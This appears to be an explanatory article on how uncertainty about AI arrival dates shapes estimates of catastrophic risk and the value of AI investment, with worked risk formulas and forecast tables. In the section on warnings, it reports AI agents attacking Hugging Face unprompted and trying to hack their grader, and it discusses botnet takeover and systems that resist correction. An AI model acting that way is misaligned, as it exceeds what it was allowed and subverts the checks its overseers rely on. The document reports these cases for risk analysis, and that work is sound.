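# How uncertainty about AI timelines affects estimates of catastrophic risk and investment in AI firms

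## The basic notions, and how widely current timelines differ

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, expressed as probabilities over future years. The milestone with the largest consequences is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive. Forecasts made since late 2024 for transformative AI and related milestones have medians ranging from 2028 to 2098.

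Anyone who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe needs a view on when advanced AI will arrive, because that determines how long researchers and governments have to make it safe. Investors need one too, because AI firms are spending heavily now on chips and buildings that only future customers can pay for.

### The terms

In a 2016 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term. The RAND review uses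 it for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but other definitions require a system to pursue goals on its own, or to match a well-educated adult in reasoning and memory. A forecast date for AGI therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

The arrival date is the date on which a milestone is reached, and a timeline is a probability distribution over that date. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, is only one feature of the distribution.

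Catastrophe here means an AI-caused outcome as bad as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Surveys use different thresholds. AI Impacts, a group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asks about extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on its latest survey. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects forecasts from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In spring 2026 it asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counts anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports. That could include a cyberattack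 that causes losses that large but leaves humans in control.

On the investment side, present value is what a future payment is worth today. Money due later is worth less, because its owner could have invested it in the meantime and because it may never come. A payment C due in t years, at a yearly discount rate r, has the present value

PV = C / (1 + r)^t

Discounted at 10% a year, $100 due in five years is worth about $62 today, and $100 due in ten years about $39. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which in AI are mainly chips, data centres and power supply. A firm pays for these assets at the start and earns revenue from them over many years, so a delay in revenue makes them worth less even if all of it eventually arrives.

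### Two timelines with the same median

Take two invented timelines for transformative AI. Both have their median at the start of 2035.

| Arrival | Narrow timeline | Long-tailed timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 2% | 25% |
| 2030–2034 | 48% | 25% |
| 2035–2036 | 30% | 4% |
| 2037–2049 | 20% | 21% |
| 2050 or later, or never | 0% | 25% |

Suppose that transformative AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives before 2030, and that any catastrophe follows quickly. The risk of catastrophe before 2030 is then 0.2% on the narrow timeline and 2.5% on the long-tailed one, more than twelve times as high. Somebody who knew only the median could not tell the two timelines apart.

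Suppose an investor buys a claim at the start of 2027 that pays $100 when transformative AI arrives, if it arrives within ten years, and nothing otherwise. The probability of a payout is 80% on the narrow timeline and 54% on the long-tailed one. Discounting at 10% a year from the middle of each period gives expected present values of about $43 and $38. These values are close because a payout on the long-tailed timeline, though less likely, often comes early. But the chance of losing the whole stake is 46% on the long-tailed timeline, compared with 20% on the narrow one, and an investor who borrowed the money will care more about that than about the average.

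Real timelines tend to have a long tail of later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which researchers put the median for machines that outperform humans at every task at 2047 but gave a 10% chance of it by 2027. The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, says its own distributions are skewed to the right, partly because it expects computing power and the research workforce to grow more slowly in later years, so a milestone that does not come soon may take much longer. According to a reader's comment on the group's post, one component of an August 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, gave a 10% chance by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031. The median is eleven months after the 10% date, and the 90% date is forty-three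 months after the median.

### When a capability exists, when it earns money, when it endangers people

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages in AI's progress. First, a system gains a capability, probably inside the company that built it. The capability then earns money once customers use it widely. Finally, AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lags may be shorter for AI. Still, as the RAND review points out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

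The value of a data centre depends mainly on when AI comes into wide paid use, but a catastrophe could become possible before then. Systems well short of general intelligence could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology, and a company can hold a powerful system for some time without selling it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also gives several reasons to expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over: the work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, automation would bring a large competitive advantage, and AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. A laboratory could then be improving its systems very quickly while most offices work much as before. In that case the danger would arrive before most of the revenue, which would be bad for both the public and shareholders.

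### Technical and chosen slowdown

In a technical slowdown, AI progress slows because the methods work less well than expected, or because chips, power, data or money run short. In a chosen slowdown, developers or governments decide to slow it. Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly called for a chosen slowdown.

Advanced AI could arrive late because of a technical obstacle or because people chose to slow development. If the cause is technical, someone still has to overcome the obstacle. After a chosen slowdown, developers may still be able to go faster, and idle computing power can build up into an overhang, which is unused potential that lets capabilities jump once development resumes.

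Forecasters do not always say which kinds of delay their timelines allow for. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that it had been vague about this. Its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its authors assumed they did not. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. AI Impacts' 2023 question included a related condition, that science continues undisrupted. FRI's AGI question has no such condition, so a panelist who expects governments to intervene has reason to give a later year.

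### The current forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones. The earliest is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A much higher bar is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August the group extrapolated to the automated coder separately from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up engineers, and company revenue. The three results nearly coincided, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters and used the same model. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought his model's output was too confident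 and lowered its 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The title and calendar of the *AI 2027* scenario do not reflect the group's present forecast. The calendar was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, as Eli Lifland, another author, explained in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

Metaculus is a platform that pools its users' predictions. Sarma and colleagues caution that its AGI question sets a lower bar than many definitions because its criteria must be checkable.

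AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. It asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) to "think feasibility, not adoption". It sent the latest survey to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at such venues.

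The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. These estimates are forecasts of the panel's opinion, so they can differ from forecasts of when the system will exist.

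| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* | Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* | Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, as a reader of the AI Futures Project cited him | TED-AI | August 2026 | November 2028 |
| Metaculus, as a reader of the AI Futures Project cited it | AGI, platform's criteria | September 2026 | February 2033 |
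| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, from Portfolio | All occupations automatable | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |

FRI's medians are not directly comparable with the others because they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. On that condition, the experts' forecast is a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 lowers these chances to roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, and moves the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving from 2050 to the late 2050s. This is only a rough guide, because it treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's beliefs.

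The table is also a snapshot, since forecasts change. Forecasters in one informal collection, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), mostly moved their estimates to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in the first months of 2026.

### How much of the spread is a matter of definition

The wording of a question can move a survey date by decades. The widest gap in the table comes from a single survey, in which AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI at 2042 and the automation of all occupations at 2098, 56 years later. The two milestones seem unlikely to be that far apart, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do nearly every job. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, suggests that respondents may picture people keeping a few roles, such as that of priest, or may not have thought the questions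 through. AI Impacts does not know the reason for the gap.

Definitions explain much less of the difference between other forecasts. Kokotajlo's TED-AI must match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard of performance than FRI's 90th-percentile professional. If definitions drove the difference, his date should be later than the FRI experts' date, but it is about 21 years earlier. FRI's panelists may be allowing for a deliberate slowdown, and FRI also requires a commercial release at a tolerable price, but a product launch and a price cut are unlikely to take 21 years. HLMI covers physical tasks too, yet its median is still eight years earlier than that of FRI's experts. Most of the difference between these groups must therefore come from different views of how fast AI will progress.

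People disagree even when they share a definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same milestone and the same model, yet their forecasts were two years apart in April. In an explanation published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed the largest remaining difference in their overall judgement to "vibes", saying that when they extrapolate from today's coding agents, 2027 or 2028 feels right to Kokotajlo and a later date feels right to him. On FRI's panel, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open question in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts across all the panel's questions. The other half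 is each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed on their central estimates.

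## Risk by a given date and risk once transformative AI arrives

Two people can disagree by a decade or more about when transformative AI will arrive and still give almost the same probability of catastrophe. They can also agree on how dangerous it will be and give figures that differ tenfold, because one is thinking of the next ten years and the other of the whole century. Splitting the estimate by arrival period shows where such differences come from:

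P(catastrophe) = Σ P(arrival in period i) × P(catastrophe | arrival in period i)

The periods must cover every possible date without overlapping, with "never" as a last period that adds nothing to the sum. The second factor is the conditional risk. For cumulative risk, such as the risk of a catastrophe before 2100, the sum leaves out arrivals after the cutoff, and the conditional risks count only catastrophes before it. The calculations below assume that any catastrophe follows arrival quickly. They also leave out catastrophes caused by weaker systems, which would need a separate term.

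### The formula with one forecaster's numbers

In September 2022, Eli Lifland's *Forecasting thread* asked readers of two online forums how the risk from AGI depends on when it arrives. As far as Lifland knew, earlier surveys had covered timelines and risk but not the relation between them. He also posted his own figures, which he called exploratory. The last two columns of the table show how they change if 20 percentage points of probability move from arrival after 2060 to arrival between 2025 and 2030.

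| AGI arrives | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to total risk | Probability after the move | Contribution after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 | 1% | 0.65 |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 | 28% | 16.8 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 | 28% | 15.4 |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 | 25% | 12.5 |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 | 18% | 8.1 |
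| Total | 100% | | 50.45% | 100% | 53.45% |

Lifland's total of 50.45% matched his starting estimate of about 50%. The match shows only that his estimates were consistent, since he derived the conditional risks from the same intuitions. He did not define AGI in the post, and a reader asked which definition he was using.

This change moves the median arrival date from about 2050 to about 2037, assuming arrival is equally likely in every year of a given period. Total risk rises by only 3 percentage points, from 50.45% to 53.45%, but the risk from arrivals before 2030 more than triples, from about 5.5% to about 17.5%.

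The effect of a timeline change on a risk estimate therefore depends on whether the estimate has a date limit. If it does, each percentage point of probability that moves from after the limit to before it adds its full conditional risk, so here 20 points at 60% add 12 points to the risk before 2030. Without a date limit, the total changes only to the extent that an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one. The same 20 points then add only 3 points, because the conditional risk rises from 45% to 60%. If conditional risk were the same in every period, the total would not change, although people would face the danger sooner.

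Lifland's estimates of conditional risk fall only gradually as the arrival date gets later. He thought that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", mainly because more time would help technical safety work. Other forecasters' estimates fall more steeply. His thread became a Metaculus question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend* (2022), which in November 2025 showed a risk of 50% if AGI arrives before 2030, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for 2060 to 2099. These are apparently the medians of the platform's users. Combined with Lifland's arrival probabilities, they give a total risk of about 22%, which the 20-point move raises to about 29%. That is a relative increase of almost a third, compared with about 6% using Lifland's own conditional risks.

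Little evidence supports either slope. Lifland's estimates were intuitions turned into numbers, and Metaculus does not expect to resolve its question until January 2125, so its users have little reason to update their answers. In late 2025 the page still included a forecast for AGI arriving before the end of 2024.

### Reading published figures

The same people can give very different risk estimates for different dates, so an estimate quoted without its date can be very misleading. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, a 150-fold increase from the first date to the last. The superforecasters' medians for the same dates were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%.

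Public statements about AI risk often come without a date, or lose it when other people repeat them. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), gave an estimate with a date. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was publicly agreeing with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the danger of AI. Fortune (2026) reports the same figure and Hubinger's remark that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

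A year earlier his chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). An earlier Axios article, *Behind the Curtain* (2025), gave his range as 10 to 25%. The best-known estimate for this century is from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten in his book *The Precipice* (2020) and repeated it in a February 2024 talk.

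Two surveys cover larger groups. AI Impacts asked the researchers in its 2023 survey several versions of its extinction question, as its *FAQ* describes. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, polled the people due to attend, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Date limit |
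|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 and 2024 | 1 in 10 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years |
| Amodei, 2025 | 10–25%, later 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, or 10% in one wording | Extinction or something similar | 100 years in some wordings, none in others |
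| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Median 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 |

None of these people was asked to assume, or said they were assuming, that transformative AI arrives in a particular period. Each person's estimate therefore reflects both when they expect it to arrive and how dangerous they think it would be. The summit's question did not mention AI as the cause, and one attendee noted that most of their own probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

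Hubinger's estimate depends heavily on his timeline. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by 2036. His overall estimate of more than 10% then implies a risk of more than 12.5% if such AI does arrive by then. If he thinks the chance of arrival is only 40%, the implied risk is more than 25%. Someone who shares his view of the danger but expects such AI much later should give a much lower figure for the decade.

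In the formula, conditional risk applies once, around the arrival of transformative AI, so his figure is also not a constant rate. With an 80% chance of arrival by 2036, at most 20% is left for later dates, and at the same conditional risk of 12.5% those later arrivals would add at most 2.5 percentage points. A 10% risk in each of ten decades would instead compound to about 65% over the century.

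Amodei's figure has no date limit as quoted, so news that moved his timeline by five years should change it only through the slope. It is unclear whether he assumes that very powerful AI will arrive. Axios explains p(doom), the term he was asked about, as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. That could mean the total risk or the risk if somebody builds superintelligence. The two are close for Amodei if he is nearly sure that it will be built, but far apart for someone who doubts it will be. It is also unclear how much of the world's reaction such a figure already includes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has argued that the higher the risk becomes, the more likely humanity is to rally against it.

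Ord's estimate of one in ten is the easiest to split into the chance that transformative AI arrives and the risk if it does, because he explained how he reached it. In *The Precipice* he started from roughly a one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task would arrive within the century. His total therefore implies a conditional risk of about one in five. But in July 2026 Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) that his median for transformative AI is now 2038. He means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress, which is if anything a higher bar than the one in the book. He therefore now sees an even chance of arrival within twelve years, rather than within a century. At a conditional risk of one in five, that alone would give a 10% risk by 2038.

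How this changes his figure for the century depends on the conditional risk. If arrival within the century is now 90% likely (an assumption, not Ord's number), the old conditional risk of 20% would give a total of 18%. To keep the total at one in ten, the conditional risk would have to fall to about one in nine. In the 2024 talk Ord saw no clear direction of change. He thought racing between companies had made things worse, better governance had helped, and the shift to language models had mixed effects. He also said that he rounds these estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten. Such coarse rounding would hide an increase from 10% to 18%.

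The estimates also cover different outcomes. Hubinger's covers only the death of everyone. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent dystopia with billions of people alive. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, pointed out that "unaligned AI" is also ambiguous. It might mean only systems that pursue their own goals, or it might also include systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner or make disastrous mistakes while trying to help. If Ord meant only some of these, his estimate for all AI risk would be higher than one in ten.

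### Do people with shorter timelines expect more risk?

The summit poll is the most direct evidence, since the same people gave both a timeline and a risk estimate. Those with shorter timelines tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. With a sample of 59, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.48 to zero. Taken at face value, the correlation means that differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, which ranged from 5% to 95%.

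The date limit can explain little of the correlation, because the attendees' median dates for AGI lay between 2027 and 2045, more than 50 years before 2100. The correlation must come mostly from the slope or from a third belief that affects both answers. For example, a person who thinks that general intelligence is a simple trick may expect it soon and also expect it to be hard to control.

The sample probably also understates the link. People who think AGI is a century away rarely make a career of preventing AI catastrophes, so the sample included hardly anyone with long timelines. A narrow range of timelines tends to weaken a correlation. The same selection makes the median risk estimate of 25% a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

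In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers expected high-level machine intelligence in about 45 years. The expected wait was 37 years in its 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and 24 years in its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which gave a median date of 2047. Although the expected wait almost halved between 2016 and 2023, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, and most versions of the extinction question in 2023 also produced a median of 5%.

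The formula predicts a change too small for the surveys to detect, so their results don't show that researchers see no connection between dates and risk. The 20-point move in Lifland's figures brought the median forward by 13 years and raised total risk by about 6% in relative terms, which would turn 5% into 5.3%. Even with Metaculus' steeper slope, 5% would become only about 6.6%. People answer such questions in round numbers (in 2022 a quarter of respondents gave 0%, while 48% gave 10% or more), so a change of that size would not show up in a median of 5%. The surveys are evidence against a slope so steep that halving the wait would double the risk, but they can't be used to distinguish a gentle slope from none.

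In 2023, respondents also gave similar answers whether or not the question included a 100-year limit. They may have been careless about dates, but the formula also predicts similar answers from people who expect high-level machine intelligence around 2047, because they think it will most likely arrive well within 100 years.

These comparisons are between different people, or between groups surveyed in different years. Whether one person should raise their risk estimate when their own timeline shortens is a separate question, and a comment in Lifland's thread shows why a table of conditional risks can't easily answer it.

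### Supposing that AI arrives late

Kokotajlo also answered the questions in Lifland's thread and was surprised by how high his own risk estimates for late arrival were. He had often said that things would probably be fine if Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, two researchers with longer timelines than his, were right about the dates. He still thought so, but he noticed that supposing AGI arrives in 2042 is different from supposing that they were right.

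Kokotajlo expected AGI much sooner than 2042. If it arrived in 2042, that could mean Cotra had understood the technology better than he had, or that he had been right about the technology but something had delayed it. His example was a frightening AI accident in 2025 that leads to a successful ban, which holds for 15 years until North Korea builds AGI anyway. He thought such a world would be more dangerous than the one Cotra expected, because by then AI would be cheaper to build, the overhang would be larger, and capabilities would improve faster once development resumed. He had little confidence in any of his figures for late arrival.

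An invented example shows how much this can matter. Anna and Ben agree that if AI is hard to build, there is a 30% chance that it arrives in the early 2040s, and a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does. They also agree that if AI is easy to build, there is only a 5% chance that it arrives that late, because a ban or something like it would have to hold it back, and a 60% risk of catastrophe if it does. They disagree only about whether AI is easy to build. Anna puts the probability at 90% and Ben at 30%.

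Anna and Ben give different estimates of the risk conditional on AI arriving in the early 2040s. For Anna, the path through a ban has a probability of 90% × 5% = 4.5%, and the path through technical difficulty has a probability of 10% × 30% = 3%. She concludes that there was probably a ban, by odds of three to two, and puts the conditional risk at 48%. For Ben, the same paths have probabilities of 1.5% and 21%, so he is 93% sure that AI was just hard to build, and his conditional risk is 32%. Their estimates differ by 16 percentage points even though both follow the rules of probability and hold identical views of each possible world.

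So one person's conditional risks should not be combined with another person's timeline. The calculation above did this with Metaculus' conditional risks and Lifland's arrival probabilities, so its totals of 22% and 29% are useful only for showing the effect of a steeper slope. If Anna adopted Ben's timeline because he had persuaded her that AI is hard to build, she would have to adopt his 32% as well.

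The same caution applies to moving 20 points from one row of Lifland's table to another while leaving the conditional risks unchanged. This is correct only if the evidence that changed his mind about the date has no bearing on the danger. A report that a chip factory will open a year early comes close to meeting that condition. A discovery that a simple training method produces general intelligence would bring the date forward, but it would also change what the AI will be like, who can build it and how well a ban would hold, so it could alter every conditional risk in the table.

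A better question would therefore specify why AGI arrives when it does, as well as the date. Forecasters could be asked how likely catastrophe is if AGI arrives in the 2040s because current methods stalled, and how likely it is if AGI arrives in the 2040s because governments held it back. Anna and Ben would agree with each other on each answer. Lifland and Metaculus asked only about the date, so their figures for late arrival are averages over both kinds of delay, weighted by how likely each forecaster thought each kind was.

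## Whether later arrival makes catastrophe less likely

Lifland's estimates of conditional risk fall as the arrival date gets later, and those on Metaculus fall faster. Both fit the common view that delay makes AI safer. The argument for that view assumes that safety research accumulates with time, institutions adapt, small accidents give warning of large ones, and people use the extra time for safety.

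### What the extra time has to achieve

An extra year of alignment research may be of little use if the systems studied are unlike the dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this as his reason for thinking that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares looking for alignment problems in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks this objection no longer applies, because researchers can now see models go wrong in ways that matter.

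McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that alignment work becomes more relevant as advanced AI approaches, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. If so, a year of work on systems just short of dangerous could be worth several years of work done before such systems exist. That favours letting development continue until researchers can learn about dangerous systems from existing models, and then slowing down, though nobody knows how close to dangerous those models would be.

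Institutions also need time to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate agreements, but they can get worse during that time. McAleese notes that a war between great powers, or tension over resources in a warming climate, could destroy the cooperation that safe development needs. The number of developers is also likely to grow as computing power gets cheaper. With more developers, competition would be fiercer and agreements harder to negotiate, and small laboratories may have no safety team and escape regulators' notice. In McAleese's worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. Slower progress in hardware would prevent this, but chipmakers have strong reasons to keep improving their products. He thinks it more feasible for firms that rent out computing power to refuse large amounts of it to customers they don't trust.

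A recent accident gives some support to the premise about warnings. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but the incident was one of two developments that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. OpenAI paused training of its newest model for just over two weeks after several alarming incidents with its agents, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

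A warning helps only if people have enough time to act on it before the disaster. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Learning from accidents also stops working once a system can prevent people from correcting it. For this reason, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try. Small accidents can still show that a training method produces bad behaviour, but they can't confirm that the repair will hold in a system able to resist further repairs.

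The weakest of the four premises is that people will use the extra time well. A company with a spare year can use it to work on safety or to build a better product, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes an industry racing for market share and investors' money. Unless those incentives change, companies will probably use much of any extra time to compete.

If an overhang makes capabilities jump at the end of a pause, developers skip the intermediate systems that researchers would have studied and that might have caused small accidents that served as warnings. How much delay remains after developers catch up depends on which work the pause stops. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project models a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first stage of training, while other research continues. The median delay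 to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates it. A pause that also stopped research would preserve more of the delay. McAleese considers having large laboratories buy enough hardware to prevent an overhang, but he concedes that this could speed up AI and do more harm than good.

### McAleese's model

McAleese uses a model to weigh the risk from superintelligence against the other threats to humanity's survival. He defines superintelligence as AI much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Creating it is a step risk, a danger that comes all at once with a single event. Nuclear war and asteroid strikes are state risks, which build up for as long as people remain exposed to them. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would nearly eliminate these other dangers, so a year of delay gives researchers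 more time but also leaves humanity exposed to them for another year.

His rule is to delay as long as another year lowers AI risk by more than it raises all the other risks. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, he put all state risks together at about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly reduction from research. Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, pose a larger risk. Ord's estimates for these add up to about 8% for the century, or roughly 0.09% a year if the risk is spread evenly, which is still less than a tenth of the reduction from research.

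The model depends on the steady fall of one percentage point a year. A reviewer of the paper doubted that going from 50% to 49% would take about as long as going from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that he had expected a growing number of researchers, doing more relevant work, to cancel out the diminishing returns. But he accepted that he might have underestimated the effect of diminishing returns, and he added an exponential decline to his graph.

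With an exponential decline the break-even point is easy to find. Let *a* be the AI risk if superintelligence arrives now, *a′* the AI risk if it arrives a year later, and *h* the chance of some other existential catastrophe during that year. Humanity survives with probability 1 − *a* if superintelligence arrives now and (1 − *h*)(1 − *a′*) if it arrives a year later. Waiting is therefore better when

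a − a′ > h(1 − a′)

The right-hand side is smaller than *h* because a disaster during the extra year makes a difference only if humanity would otherwise have survived superintelligence. When the AI risk is close to 50%, the right-hand side is about half of *h*. If research removes 2% of the remaining AI risk each year, the first year lowers that risk from 50% to 49%, as in McAleese's version.

| Yearly risk from other sources | Best delay | AI risk on arrival | Total risk |
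|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (from Ord's estimates) | About 120 years | 4% | 14% |
| 0.5% | About 45 years | 20% | 36% |
| 1% | About 20 years | 33% | 46% |
| 2% | None | 50% | 50% |

Other dangers outweigh the benefit of delay only if they are about twenty times as large as Ord's estimates imply, or if research is about twenty times less productive than McAleese guessed. Neither seems likely. McAleese writes in his summary that delay helps when AI risk is high relative to other risks. That is true here because research removes a fixed share of AI risk each year, so the reduction is large when the risk is large. If research made no progress, waiting would not reduce AI risk, however high it was.

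The same reviewer questioned whether an aligned superintelligence would end other dangers. If it wouldn't, people would face those dangers whenever it arrived, and waiting would add less risk than the table suggests. The omissions that could make delay look too safe are more worrying. McAleese discusses overhang and the growing number of developers but doesn't quantify them. Either could slow the yearly fall in AI risk or turn it into a rise, and then a 120-year delay would be a very bad idea.

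### Three worlds with the same arrival date

How much the risk falls with each year of delay also depends on what causes the delay. Suppose everyone expected transformative AI in 2030, when it would have carried a 40% risk of catastrophe, but it arrives in 2040.

| Why it came ten years late | What researchers could study | Idle computing power in 2040 | Who could build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem proved hard | Slowly improving systems, perhaps of the wrong kind until near the end | Little, because developers kept using what they had | Whoever found the missing method, and soon their rivals |
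| Money ran out | Capable systems, but with fewer paid researchers | Some, sold off cheaply | Anyone who bought the cheap chips |
| Developers agreed to slow down | Systems just short of dangerous | A lot, unless the agreement also limited chips | Members of the agreement and anyone outside it |

Suppose research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year if the problem proved hard (leaving a 33% risk in 2040), 1% if money ran out (36%), and 6% if developers agreed to slow down and had near-dangerous systems to examine (22%). The annual rates are invented, but their order follows from the table, since the agreed slowdown gives researchers the best material to study and leaves companies able to pay them.

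An agreed slowdown could be the safest kind of delay if the agreement holds. If it collapses in 2040 and developers race to use the idle chips, the risk might be 15 percentage points higher, at 37%, which is worse than in either of the other worlds. With these numbers, an agreed slowdown is still safer than a delay caused by technical difficulty unless the chance of such a collapse is above about 75%.

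### Amodei's "extra year or two"

In his September essay, Amodei calls for an agreed slowdown, in which training and technical progress would continue at a slower rate, to give safety work time to keep up. He cites the Hugging Face incident and much faster AI progress since about the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI systems increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His plan has three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

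An Anthropic co-founder believes that if developers spent "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He would use the time to run operations better and to work on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

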